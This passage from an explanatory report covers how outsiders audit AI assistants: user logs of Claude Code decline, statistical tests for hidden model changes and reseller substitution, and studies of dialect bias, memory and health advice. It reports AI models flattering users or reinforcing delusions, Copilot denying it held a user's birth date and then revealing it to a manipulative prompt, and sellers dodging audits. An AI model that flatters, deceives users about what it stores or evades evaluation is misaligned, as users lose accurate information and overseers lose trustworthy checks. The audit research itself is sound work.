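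The ratio of reads to edits varies across other people's records. In SyFI TraceLab's pool, Claude made about 64,000 reads and 37,000 edits, or 1.7 reads per edit. The project in *Claude Code Session Log Analysis* had 644 reads and 990 edits, or about 0.65 reads per edit. Vanik's "degraded" ratio of 2.0 is higher than both, so only the change within his own work could be a sign of trouble. Even that change is an imperfect measure, because an agent can also read a file through the command line, which doesn't count as a "read".

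Users' behavior also changes. Someone who has had a bad week writes more warnings into her prompts and interrupts sooner, so the rise in interruptions could reflect worse work by the assistant, less patience from the user, or both. Vanik's stop hook also altered the sessions it was measuring by forcing the model to continue.

Selective attention may have affected the stop-hook count most. Vanik added each phrase after an incident, so the list reflects what annoyed him at the time. The zero before 8 March may be entirely because the script didn't exist yet. The older transcripts still contained the model's messages, so he could have searched them for the same phrases, but he doesn't report doing so. Some flagged phrases may also have been true. One developer on Hacker News said Claude had correctly identified pre-existing faults in their projects.

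*Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post on the affair, reports another objection: that nobody should trust an analysis written by the model it criticises. This is a good reason to doubt the interpretation, but a weaker reason to doubt the counts, which anyone with the files could repeat. The February counts do need rechecking, because the analysis gives 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model. A prompt normally needs at least one request, so the February record is probably incomplete, which undermines the claim that requests rose 80-fold in March.

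The complaint still had substance. Several measures moved in the same direction over thousands of tool calls, and TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes Laurenzo saying that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences. Colleagues talk to one another, so their accounts aren't independent, but they are unlikely to have all changed their projects in the same way. The logs are good evidence that Claude Code was behaving differently in Vanik's work, but they don't show how much of the difference came from Anthropic's changes and how much from his.

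Logs can provide stronger evidence when they record the setting in question. *Thinking Depth Regression* describes a second study, in which Sean Swanson examined 119,866 API calls to see how long Anthropic's servers kept a conversation in temporary storage. From 1 February to 5 March, every entry used the one-hour option. From 8 March, 83% to 93% used a five-minute option, which can use up a subscriber's allowance faster. Swanson didn't have to infer the change from Claude's behaviour. Anthropic staff confirmed that the program chose between the two options.

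Users cannot determine a company's motives from their own logs. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. The company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but denied degrading its models on purpose. A lower default effort setting would look the same in a session file whether the company chose it to save money or to spare users a frozen screen.

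### A minimum record

Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains told LeadDev (*How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis*, 2026) that unannounced changes leave developers guessing whether a problem comes from their code, their prompt, the model or the tools. A short, regular record reduces the guessing, provided the user starts it before anything seems wrong.

| Item | For a coding agent | For the voter |
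|---|---|---|
| Date | Day and time of each run | The same |
| Version | Program version and model name | App version and the model name on the screen |
| Settings | Effort, adaptive thinking, the user's own instruction files | Memory and web search, on or off |
| Fixed test tasks | Ten small jobs on a frozen copy of a project | The same ten questions, each in a new chat |
| Outcome | Whether the code passes tests written beforehand | The sources cited, and whether a known fact is right |

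The fixed tasks are the most informative part of the record because they stay the same while the user's projects and mood change. She should decide what counts as a pass before she sees the results and keep the full output in case she later thinks of a better measure. If the pass rate falls, she can change one setting at a time and repeat the tasks on the same day. If Vanik had run the same jobs with adaptive thinking on and off, he would have had direct evidence about the most likely cause. The user can also repeat the tasks with an older version of the program. If the fault disappears, it probably lies in the software on her machine.

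A user who runs ten tasks three times each gets 30 results, enough to notice a fall from 24 passes to 12. A 3% drop like the one Anthropic found would mean about one extra failure, which she couldn't distinguish from chance. The next section explains the statistical tests that detect smaller changes.

The tasks also have to resemble real use. *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that a daily public benchmark of Claude Code showed nothing unusual around the time of Laurenzo's complaint. A test that always opens a new session would never have triggered the caching bug, which occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour. At least one of the ten tasks should therefore resume a session left idle since the day before.

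## How can an outsider tell that the model behind a service has changed?

With a fixed set of ten tasks, a user can notice a large fall in quality but will miss small changes, including those that alter the answers without making them worse. Researchers have built more sensitive tests for the API, where a tester can send the same request thousands of times to an endpoint (the address at which a provider offers one named model).

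At least six things can alter an endpoint's answers while its name stays the same. The provider may switch to a new version. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) matched this change to the company's public changelog. The provider may also compress the model by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. It may fine-tune the model, or edit only the system prompt. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of Grok, the assistant on the social network X, in three separate incidents, which its developer blamed on rogue employees and a bad update. Requests may also go by mistake to a server configured for something else. Finally, a seller may deliberately substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer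 pays for.

Detecting a substituted model requires a different comparison from detecting other changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between testing which of two models is answering and testing whether an endpoint has changed while its provider considers the model the same. The first test requires trusted answers from the real model. The second requires only earlier answers from the same endpoint, but it won't detect the substitution if a reseller has served a different model since its first day.

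In the best-known early study of change, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested ChatGPT in 2023 by giving the same tasks to two releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, several months apart. According to *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025), performance changed significantly, improving on some tasks and worsening on others. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI had openly labelled the releases as different versions, so the study did not catch a hidden change. The study also took thousands of queries. A later project, DailyBench, ran a set of standard tasks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

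### The two-sample test

Suppose a tester sends an endpoint the voter's question about health care many times, and 70% of the answers name a particular policy. A month later, 60% do. Either the service has changed or the difference is due to chance. A two-sample test calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the old and new answers come from the same probability distribution (the null hypothesis). If the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, usually 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and reports a change.

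That limit sets the false alarm rate, which is how often the test reports a change when there has been none. Power is how often the test reports a change that has really happened, and it depends on the size of the change. For two percentages, p₁ before and p₂ after, the number of answers needed from each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 to 80% power. With 70% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 answers from each period. Because the difference is squared, small changes are expensive to detect. A fall in a pass rate from 80% to 77% requires about 2,900 runs in each period.

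Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor tests every day at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Dima and colleagues face the same problem because they compare many features of a text at once, such as its emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 30 daily tests, the threshold for each test would be 0.17%, and the example would need about 715 answers per period instead of 353.

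### Model equality testing

Counting how often one policy appears ignores everything else in the answers. In October 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing whole texts. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted reference and to the endpoint, then measures how similar the answers are within each group and between the groups. The measure, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

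MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, b and b′ are two answers from the endpoint, E is the average, and k measures how similar two texts are. If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, the true value is zero.

Most of the method's efficiency comes from the choice of k. A score that counts only identical answers could in principle detect any difference, but two long answers are almost never identical, so it would detect almost nothing in a small sample. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers contain the same token, a score related to the Hamming distance. If two reference answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two endpoint answers also match at 20, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer at only 16, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 2 × 16 = 8 before any rescaling. To test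 whether chance could produce that value, the tester can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original.

In simulations, the researchers asked models to continue 25 random Wikipedia passages in five languages, with up to 50 tokens per answer. With ten answers per passage, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written). It was much weaker against the mildest compression, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code, unlike the test passages. It always detected a swap between two different models, except within the Llama family, where power fell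 to about 75%.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Some endpoints were further from the published model than a completely different model would have been, so a customer who chose an endpoint by the model's name could have been badly misled. The comparison was possible because Meta had released the weights. With a closed model such as GPT or Claude, the tester has to use the developer's own API as the reference and cannot independently check it.

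### Cheaper alarms for continuous monitoring

A test that costs $1 is cheap once, but expensive if a monitor runs it hourly on hundreds of endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost by using log probabilities, which contain more information than the words a model happens to choose. Their method, log probability tracking, sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, because the server processes many customers' requests together and sends requests to different chips. The tester therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests in each period and computes

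S = (1/m) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i before and after, and m is the number of tokens observed. Shuffling the requests between periods again gives the p-value.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. They scored each method by its AUC, roughly the probability that it ranks an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, a short algebra test 0.878 and model equality testing 0.670. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, a year of hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 with log probability tracking, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with model equality testing. Log probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but every method had difficulty detecting LoRA, a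 lighter form of fine-tuning.

The group monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. To limit false alarms, it counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. It could not confirm the changes independently. When it asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes, which is some evidence that a model with a fixed version name can stay the same.

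Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities. In 2026 largely the same group published a method that needs only the text of the reply. It relies on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. A model gives each possible token a score z, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose two tokens are tied for the highest score and a small change to the model raises one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities move from 50–50 to about 50.2–49.8, which is almost impossible to notice. At 0.001, the model picks the higher-scoring token more than 99.99% of the time.

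Chauvin and colleagues use the term "border inputs" for prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes to the model become very easy to detect in almost all cases with these prompts, but undetectable with prompts where one token is the most likely. Exact ties should be rare, but rounding and server noise make them common enough to use. The tester sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that return more than one answer. Later, the tester resends these prompts and checks whether the same set of answers comes back.

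The simplest test counts any answer that appears in one period but not the other as a change. If k tokens are equally likely, the false alarm rate is at most k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ for the first period plus the same expression for the second, where n is the number of replies in that period. When two tokens are tied, three later replies will all be the same by chance a quarter of the time, while ten will all be the same only about 0.2% of the time. The researchers used five prompts with three replies each, averaged the differences, and in live monitoring counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

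At the same prices and hourly schedule as before, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the closest text-only alternative cost $67 and reached 0.88. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, set up earlier, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. A changelog directly confirmed only one of these, the Together AI redirection. The method doesn't work where the service hides the model's reasoning, because the first output token is then invisible.

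### Substitution by a seller who expects a test

An accidental change affects test requests like any others, but a dishonest seller can try to avoid being caught. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell them. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Of 24 endpoints they tested directly, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to special prompts with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Any paper that relied on these endpoints may have reported results for the wrong model.

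Fingerprints work well when the substitute is clearly different. *KBF* (2026), which uses the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint, detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms on 16 honest controls. False alarms matter because a false accusation can ruin an honest reseller, and 16 controls are too few to show that they are rare. Even if the true false alarm rate were 17%, 16 independent trials would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time.

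Subtle substitutions are harder to detect. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Will Cai and colleagues tried text-based tests on adversarial providers in 2025 and concluded that software alone is unreliable against them. The substitutions included quantized models, whose answers closely resemble the original's, and random replacement of only some of the traffic. Partial replacement shrinks the difference a tester has to detect. Suppose the real model names the policy in 70% of its answers and a substitute does so in 60%. If the seller sends one request in ten to the substitute, the overall share falls only to 69%, and the tester needs about 33,000 answers from each source, instead of the 353 needed when every request goes to the substitute. At the same replacement rate, the MMD falls to 1% of its full value.

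A seller can also recognise the test and answer it with the real model. A long series of requests containing only "x" is easy to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a test designed to avoid detectable patterns in its queries. The tester compares the replies with those from an authentic copy of the model that they run themselves.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses partial substitution directly. Like the rank-based test, it needs the weights of the claimed model. Honest providers choose different temperatures, add penalties against repeated words, or insert a default system prompt, so the method uses a broader null hypothesis, that the endpoint runs the claimed model in one of many legitimate configurations.

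The tester sends each prompt once and runs the reply through a local copy of the claimed model. At each position the copy gives the surprisal s, the negative log probability of the token that appeared, as well as the average surprisal H and variance σ² expected at that position. The score for the whole reply is

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

A typical reply from the claimed model scores near zero. A reply from another model may contain words that the claimed model would rarely choose, which raises the score. The tester then finds the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the shift that an honest provider's settings would cause. A substitute used for only some requests still leaves a few unusually high scores, so the tester counts the replies that score above 3. To set a limit for this count, the tester generates replies from the local copy in 16 to 19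 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the tester finds the count that honest batches exceed only 5% of the time, then uses the largest of these counts as the limit. With 200 requests, the limit was between 5 and 8.

The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, which served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The researchers then mixed replies from six cheaper models into batches from the real models. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test setting. The previous Qwen release was the hardest to detect. In one setting, the test detected it 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% with 400. In another, with longer replies from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when the substitute answered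 a quarter of the requests. Cai and colleagues' warning therefore still applies to close substitutes.

The researchers adapted model equality testing and the rank-based test to the same wider null hypothesis, and neither detected any of the 10% mixtures. The company designed one of the methods and adapted the competing ones, so another group should repeat the comparison. The test mixtures were also artificial, and a seller who has read the paper may choose its substitutes more carefully.

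### Choosing a test

| Method | Access and reference | Cost | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text; trusted model or earlier answers | Under $1 per audit; $146 a year if hourly | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities; earlier answers | $0.14 a year if hourly | One step of fine-tuning |
| Border inputs | Text, at the lowest temperature; earlier answers | $2.20 a year if hourly | One step of fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.87 |
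| API-TAIL | Text; weights of the claimed model | Under $0.16 per audit, plus two to eight minutes on a graphics chip | 5% of requests from a different model family; 10% from most relatives |

The changes in the last column are small in two different senses. One fine-tuning step is a tiny change that affects every answer, whereas a 5% substitution is a large change that affects few of them. Log probability tracking and border inputs can also react to a new chip or a software update. API-TAIL is designed to tolerate many such differences, and endpoints with heavy quantization passed it on short replies. A monitor with a small budget could run one of the two cheap methods continuously and pay for a more specific test when it signals a change.

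These methods are all hard to use on the voter's phone. Her app doesn't show log probabilities or let her set the temperature, and an answer that draws on a web search can change because the news has changed. She could compare large batches of repeated chats with search and memory turned off, but that would test the assistant with settings she rarely uses.

### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Even a provider with full access can take weeks to tell a fault from noise. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September of that year. On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer texts. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates code for a chip,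 and could make the system drop the most likely next token.

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. An outsider who sent 200 independent requests would have reached a wrong server fewer than two times on average. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic increased the share of requests affected, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Requests also weren't independent, because once a user had reached a wrong server, later messages in the exchange were likely to go there too. One tester could therefore have correctly reported that almost all replies were faulty while another correctly reported that none were.

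Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The compiler fault depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and then work. Anthropic writes that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company did not at first connect them with the traffic change.

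A distribution test might have detected the stray characters sooner than an accuracy test, because a correct answer with one Thai word in it is still unusual text. The early misrouting would have been hard to detect with any of the methods above. To find it, a monitor would have needed many accounts on each platform and separate results for each account, so that averaging didn't hide a few bad sessions.

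### Intent, cause and harm

A positive test means that two sets of answers probably come from different distributions, but it doesn't establish that anyone meant to deceive. Zhang and colleagues describe an endpoint as making a "deceptive model claim" only if its fingerprint matches a specific model other than the one advertised, and they say even a match doesn't establish the operator's intent. A reseller may itself have bought access from a dishonest supplier. API-TAIL flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones because the provider adds a system prompt to every request, a practice it openly documents. Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outside tests can't confirm or refute that, and neither could users' logs in the Claude Code case.

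It is equally hard to tell what caused a change. Log probability tracking responds to new weights, a new system prompt and new hardware alike. Outsiders can narrow the possible causes by testing the same model at several providers, because a change at only one provider probably comes from that provider's set-up. To narrow them further, outsiders need the provider's records or, as a later section explains, hardware that can prove which model is running.

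A detectable change does not necessarily harm users. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial fix to how the service converts tokens into text. The 2023 study of ChatGPT found improvements as well as declines. To find out whether users are worse off, an outsider has to measure that directly, for example by checking whether the answers are correct. Gao and colleagues note that their test can do this if k records only whether an answer passes a check, but it will then miss any change that leaves the pass rate the same.

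## How can researchers test assistants without the company's help?

To test whether an assistant serves people well, researchers need realistic requests and a standard for judging the replies. Without the company's help, they can write matched requests, invent users with a history, recruit real users to ask set questions, or collect conversations people have already had. Matched requests give researchers the most control, while past conversations are closest to ordinary use.

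### Matched prompts

Researchers can apply paired testing to chatbots by sending matched prompts, which differ in one feature, and comparing the quality of the replies. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) apply this method to dialects of English in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. The researcher collects questions that a chatbot's users really ask, rewrites them in several dialects, submits every version and scores the replies. The scoring standard depends on the chatbot's purpose. A shopping assistant should answer a direct question, but a maths tutor may be right to withhold the solution.

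Rewriting is the hardest step, because it can change more than the dialect. Earlier studies used tweets in African American English that online workers were paid to "translate" into standard American English. The workers were asked to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, but some also removed swear words. If a model responded more harshly to the original tweets, the swearing could have been the cause. Harvey and colleagues instead used Multi-VALUE, a program that inserts grammatical features linguists have documented in each dialect.

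Researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 prompts in standard American, African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Some versions also lacked capitals and punctuation or contained typing errors. They entered the prompts by hand in Amazon's app, using a new account and clearing the chat each time. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English.

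Much of the problem came from one grammatical feature. When a question about a product included the verb "to be", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered wrongly 6 times out of 108. When the verb was missing ("This jacket machine washable?"), it failed 25 times out of 36, searching for other products instead of answering. This finding is specific enough for Amazon to act on. However, the 144 prompts appear to be variations on about six questions, so they provide weaker evidence than 144 separate questions would. The prompts also came from software, and real speakers of a dialect may phrase their questions differently, so Harvey and colleagues claim only that Rufus handles text with these features badly.

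### The programming interface and the product

Entering hundreds of prompts by hand is slow, so researchers often automate their tests through the API. Amazon's Rufus has no public API, so Harvey and colleagues made a copy by giving GPT-4o mini a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. They then sent the copy 1,620 prompts. The copy and the real Rufus agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty. This is weak evidence that the copy was good if both rarely expressed uncertainty, because two systems that each express it in 5% of their answers must agree at least 90% of the time. The copy also had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers couldn't use it to check whether answers were correct.

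Even the provider's own API can give different results from the app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the app, within seconds of each other. Across seven systems and nine sets of questions, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The gap varied widely, and sometimes the app did better. On questions that test whether a model sides with the user regardless of the facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API.

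The hidden system prompt is an obvious possible cause. When the researchers added publicly circulated versions of these prompts to their API requests, the answers became about as inconsistent as the app's, but the average accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures ignore the direction of each gap, so they are larger than the 3.4-point average.) The circulated prompts may have been out of date, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the app and the API ran exactly the same model, so an outsider can measure the gap but can't tell which part of the product causes it.

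Results from the API and the chat window can differ more in long conversations. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand for half of the conversations and used the API for the rest. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in the chat window. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and reversed, so researchers can't correct API results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The two human graders agreed only moderately on individual replies, but the main results held whichever grader the researchers used.

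### Invented users

Both comparisons excluded personalisation. Wang, Baumann and colleagues turned off memory and chat history, and Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats. A clean account is useful for comparing matched prompts because nothing else differs between the requests, but it shows only what a new user would see. If the voter's assistant has stored a note that she distrusts newspapers, a clean account won't reproduce the answers she gets about the Senate candidates.

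Researchers can create sock puppets, or artificial accounts, and give each one a history. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) used them to study what chatbots remember. They invented two people and gave each about 83 personal details, including health problems, finances and family. They made the details unusual so that a chatbot that repeated one had probably remembered it. In June and July 2026, a program ran about 3,800 sessions with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. It used their web pages because the providers' APIs lack long-term memory.

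The invented users mentioned their details while asking for ordinary help, without asking the chatbot to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history but kept the saved memory, and asked about each detail. ChatGPT had kept 81% of the details and Claude 31%. Across the chatbots, the memory that users could inspect held about 20% less than the tests uncovered. In one case, Copilot said it didn't have a user's birth date when asked directly, then revealed it in response to a more manipulative prompt. After the researchers deleted everything and waited 48 hours, all five chatbots still disclosed some details.

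A lucky guess is unlikely for an unusual value such as an address, but not for something like gender. Two invented people on free accounts are also too few to represent all users. The study left out Grok because of its defences against automated use, and dropped Meta AI and Perplexity after their companies withdrew the memory features.

Invented users can also be too simple. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes sock puppets that follow fixed rules as "flat", because they behave more predictably than people do. It proposes having an AI agent play each user from a detailed description. That should produce more varied behaviour, but researchers still need real users to check whether the variety is realistic.

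### Crowds of ordinary users

Real users bring their own memories, settings and habits to a test. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States to log in to their own accounts, paste in 13 prompts and copy the replies into a survey. The participants were divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The researchers also sent the same prompts to the matching models through the API.

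Answers in people's own accounts varied much more than answers from the API. Asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API replies but in only 35% of replies to real users. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from personalisation, because the participants used the app and the researchers used the API, and the two can give different answers even for a user with no history. To separate the effects, each participant could ask the same question twice, once normally and once in a temporary chat.

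The study also tested three kinds of simulated user. Those built from a short personal profile tended to get even more varied recommendations than the real users did. Making sock puppets more diverse can therefore exaggerate how much recommendations vary, so researchers need some results from real accounts to calibrate them. Such results are hard to collect. The study's researchers stopped at 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer surveys.

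Crowds can also look for faults that researchers did not think to test. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites research in which regular users found failures that experts had missed, especially failures that arise only in particular contexts. Some projects therefore invite the public to submit harmful outputs. These reports show that a fault exists but not how common it is, because people submit the replies that struck them. Contributors' explanations also need checking, since *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that participants in crowd studies often disagree and may rely on folk theories of how a system works. Researchers can check the crowd's suspicions with matched-prompt tests.

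### Donated conversations

In a data donation study, users give researchers records of conversations they had for their own purposes. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The volunteers exported their full ChatGPT histories, used a program on their own computers to remove names and similar details, and uploaded the rest with their age and gender. Other researchers have obtained such records through the European right of access. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users requested and donated their histories this way, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used donated histories to study ChatGPT's memory.

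Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found 15,555 health conversations among the 202,590 they received. Another company's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or less. By that measure, 21% to 26% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. Typical faults were harmful advice and failure to refer the user to a professional.

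The researchers then gave the judge a profile of each user, drawn from that person's earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe now counted as high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, since an exercise plan that suits most people can hurt someone who has mentioned a recent operation. A test that uses isolated prompts would miss these risks.

These figures are a model's ratings rather than counts of injuries. One of the authors read 128 of the flagged conversations and found a specific fault in each, but the authors don't report having clinicians score them independently. Scoring a conversation by its worst reply also makes long conversations more likely to be rated high-risk. If each reply has a 2% chance of a low score, a conversation with five replies has about a 10% chance of being high-risk, and one with 20 replies has about a 33% chance.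 This complicates the finding that newer ChatGPT models were mostly riskier than older ones, which the authors suggest may be partly due to longer conversations.

Laboratory tests of health advice have reported much higher failure rates. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a study with simulated patients in which ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials. These results don't conflict with those from donated conversations, because the study's researchers chose which diseases to simulate, while donated records include many requests for general health information. Laboratory prompts are better for testing how an assistant handles a specified emergency and for comparing models on equal terms, but donated conversations give a better estimate of how often things go wrong in use, provided the donors resemble other users.

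### Who volunteers

Most people who could donate their conversations don't. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which about 80% of participants were willing to donate data, but only about a third of those completed the process, or roughly 27% of everyone asked. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports almost the same share for ChatGPT histories, with 767 donors among 2,884 participants. All 2,884 were regular ChatGPT users and experienced survey takers.

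Donors can differ from other users in ways that affect the result. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 people who donated chats from the companion service Character.AI were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate. A study of emotional dependence based on these chats alone could easily overstate the problem. The researchers adjusted for these differences with a statistical model of who donates, but such a model can't fully correct for unmeasured ones.

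The health study drew on a similarly selective group. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which describes the same panel, reports that 66% of its members were men and warns against treating the results as national estimates. The bias could go either way. Someone with a serious illness may have more risky conversations than average, but may also be less willing to donate them or may delete them before exporting the rest. Researchers can ask everyone they invite a few questions about health and chatbot use before requesting their conversations, then compare the people who donate with those who refuse.

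### How many clean conversations are enough?

Suppose a researcher runs 300 conversations and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n conversations is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which the probability of n clean conversations, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean conversations, the researcher can rule out failure rates above about 1%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 clean conversations.

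Even a low failure rate can affect many people. Jarin and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at 900 million users a week. If each user had one conversation a week, a 1% failure rate would mean 9 million failures a week, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 90,000.

The table shows how long the conversations would take at 150 messages every three hours, the limit Wang, Baumann and colleagues set themselves when testing apps.

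| Conversations without a failure | Failure rates ruled out | Time, one message each | Time, 20 messages each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | 6 hours | 5 days |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 days | 50 days |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 25 days | 500 days |

These bounds are best cases, because conversations are often not independent. If 30 donors each supply ten conversations, and conversations from the same donor are correlated at 0.2, the 300 conversations carry about as much information as 107 independent ones (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)), and the bound rises from 1% to 2.8%. If the judge notices only 80% of failures, the bound also rises, to 3 / (0.8 × n), or 1.25% for 300 independent conversations. A single confirmed failure among the 300 would raise the 1% bound to about 1.6%.

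The bound also applies only to the kind of conversation in the sample. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers who plan lessons use the same models very differently from programmers, which makes an overall failure rate hard to interpret. A researcher who finds no failures in three hundred recipes learns almost nothing about the advice an assistant gives someone in a mental health crisis. She can find rare failures faster by concentrating on difficult cases, as people do when they deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But she then can't use the results to estimate how often ordinary users encounter those failures, unless she knows how common the difficult cases are.

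### What uninvited researchers risk

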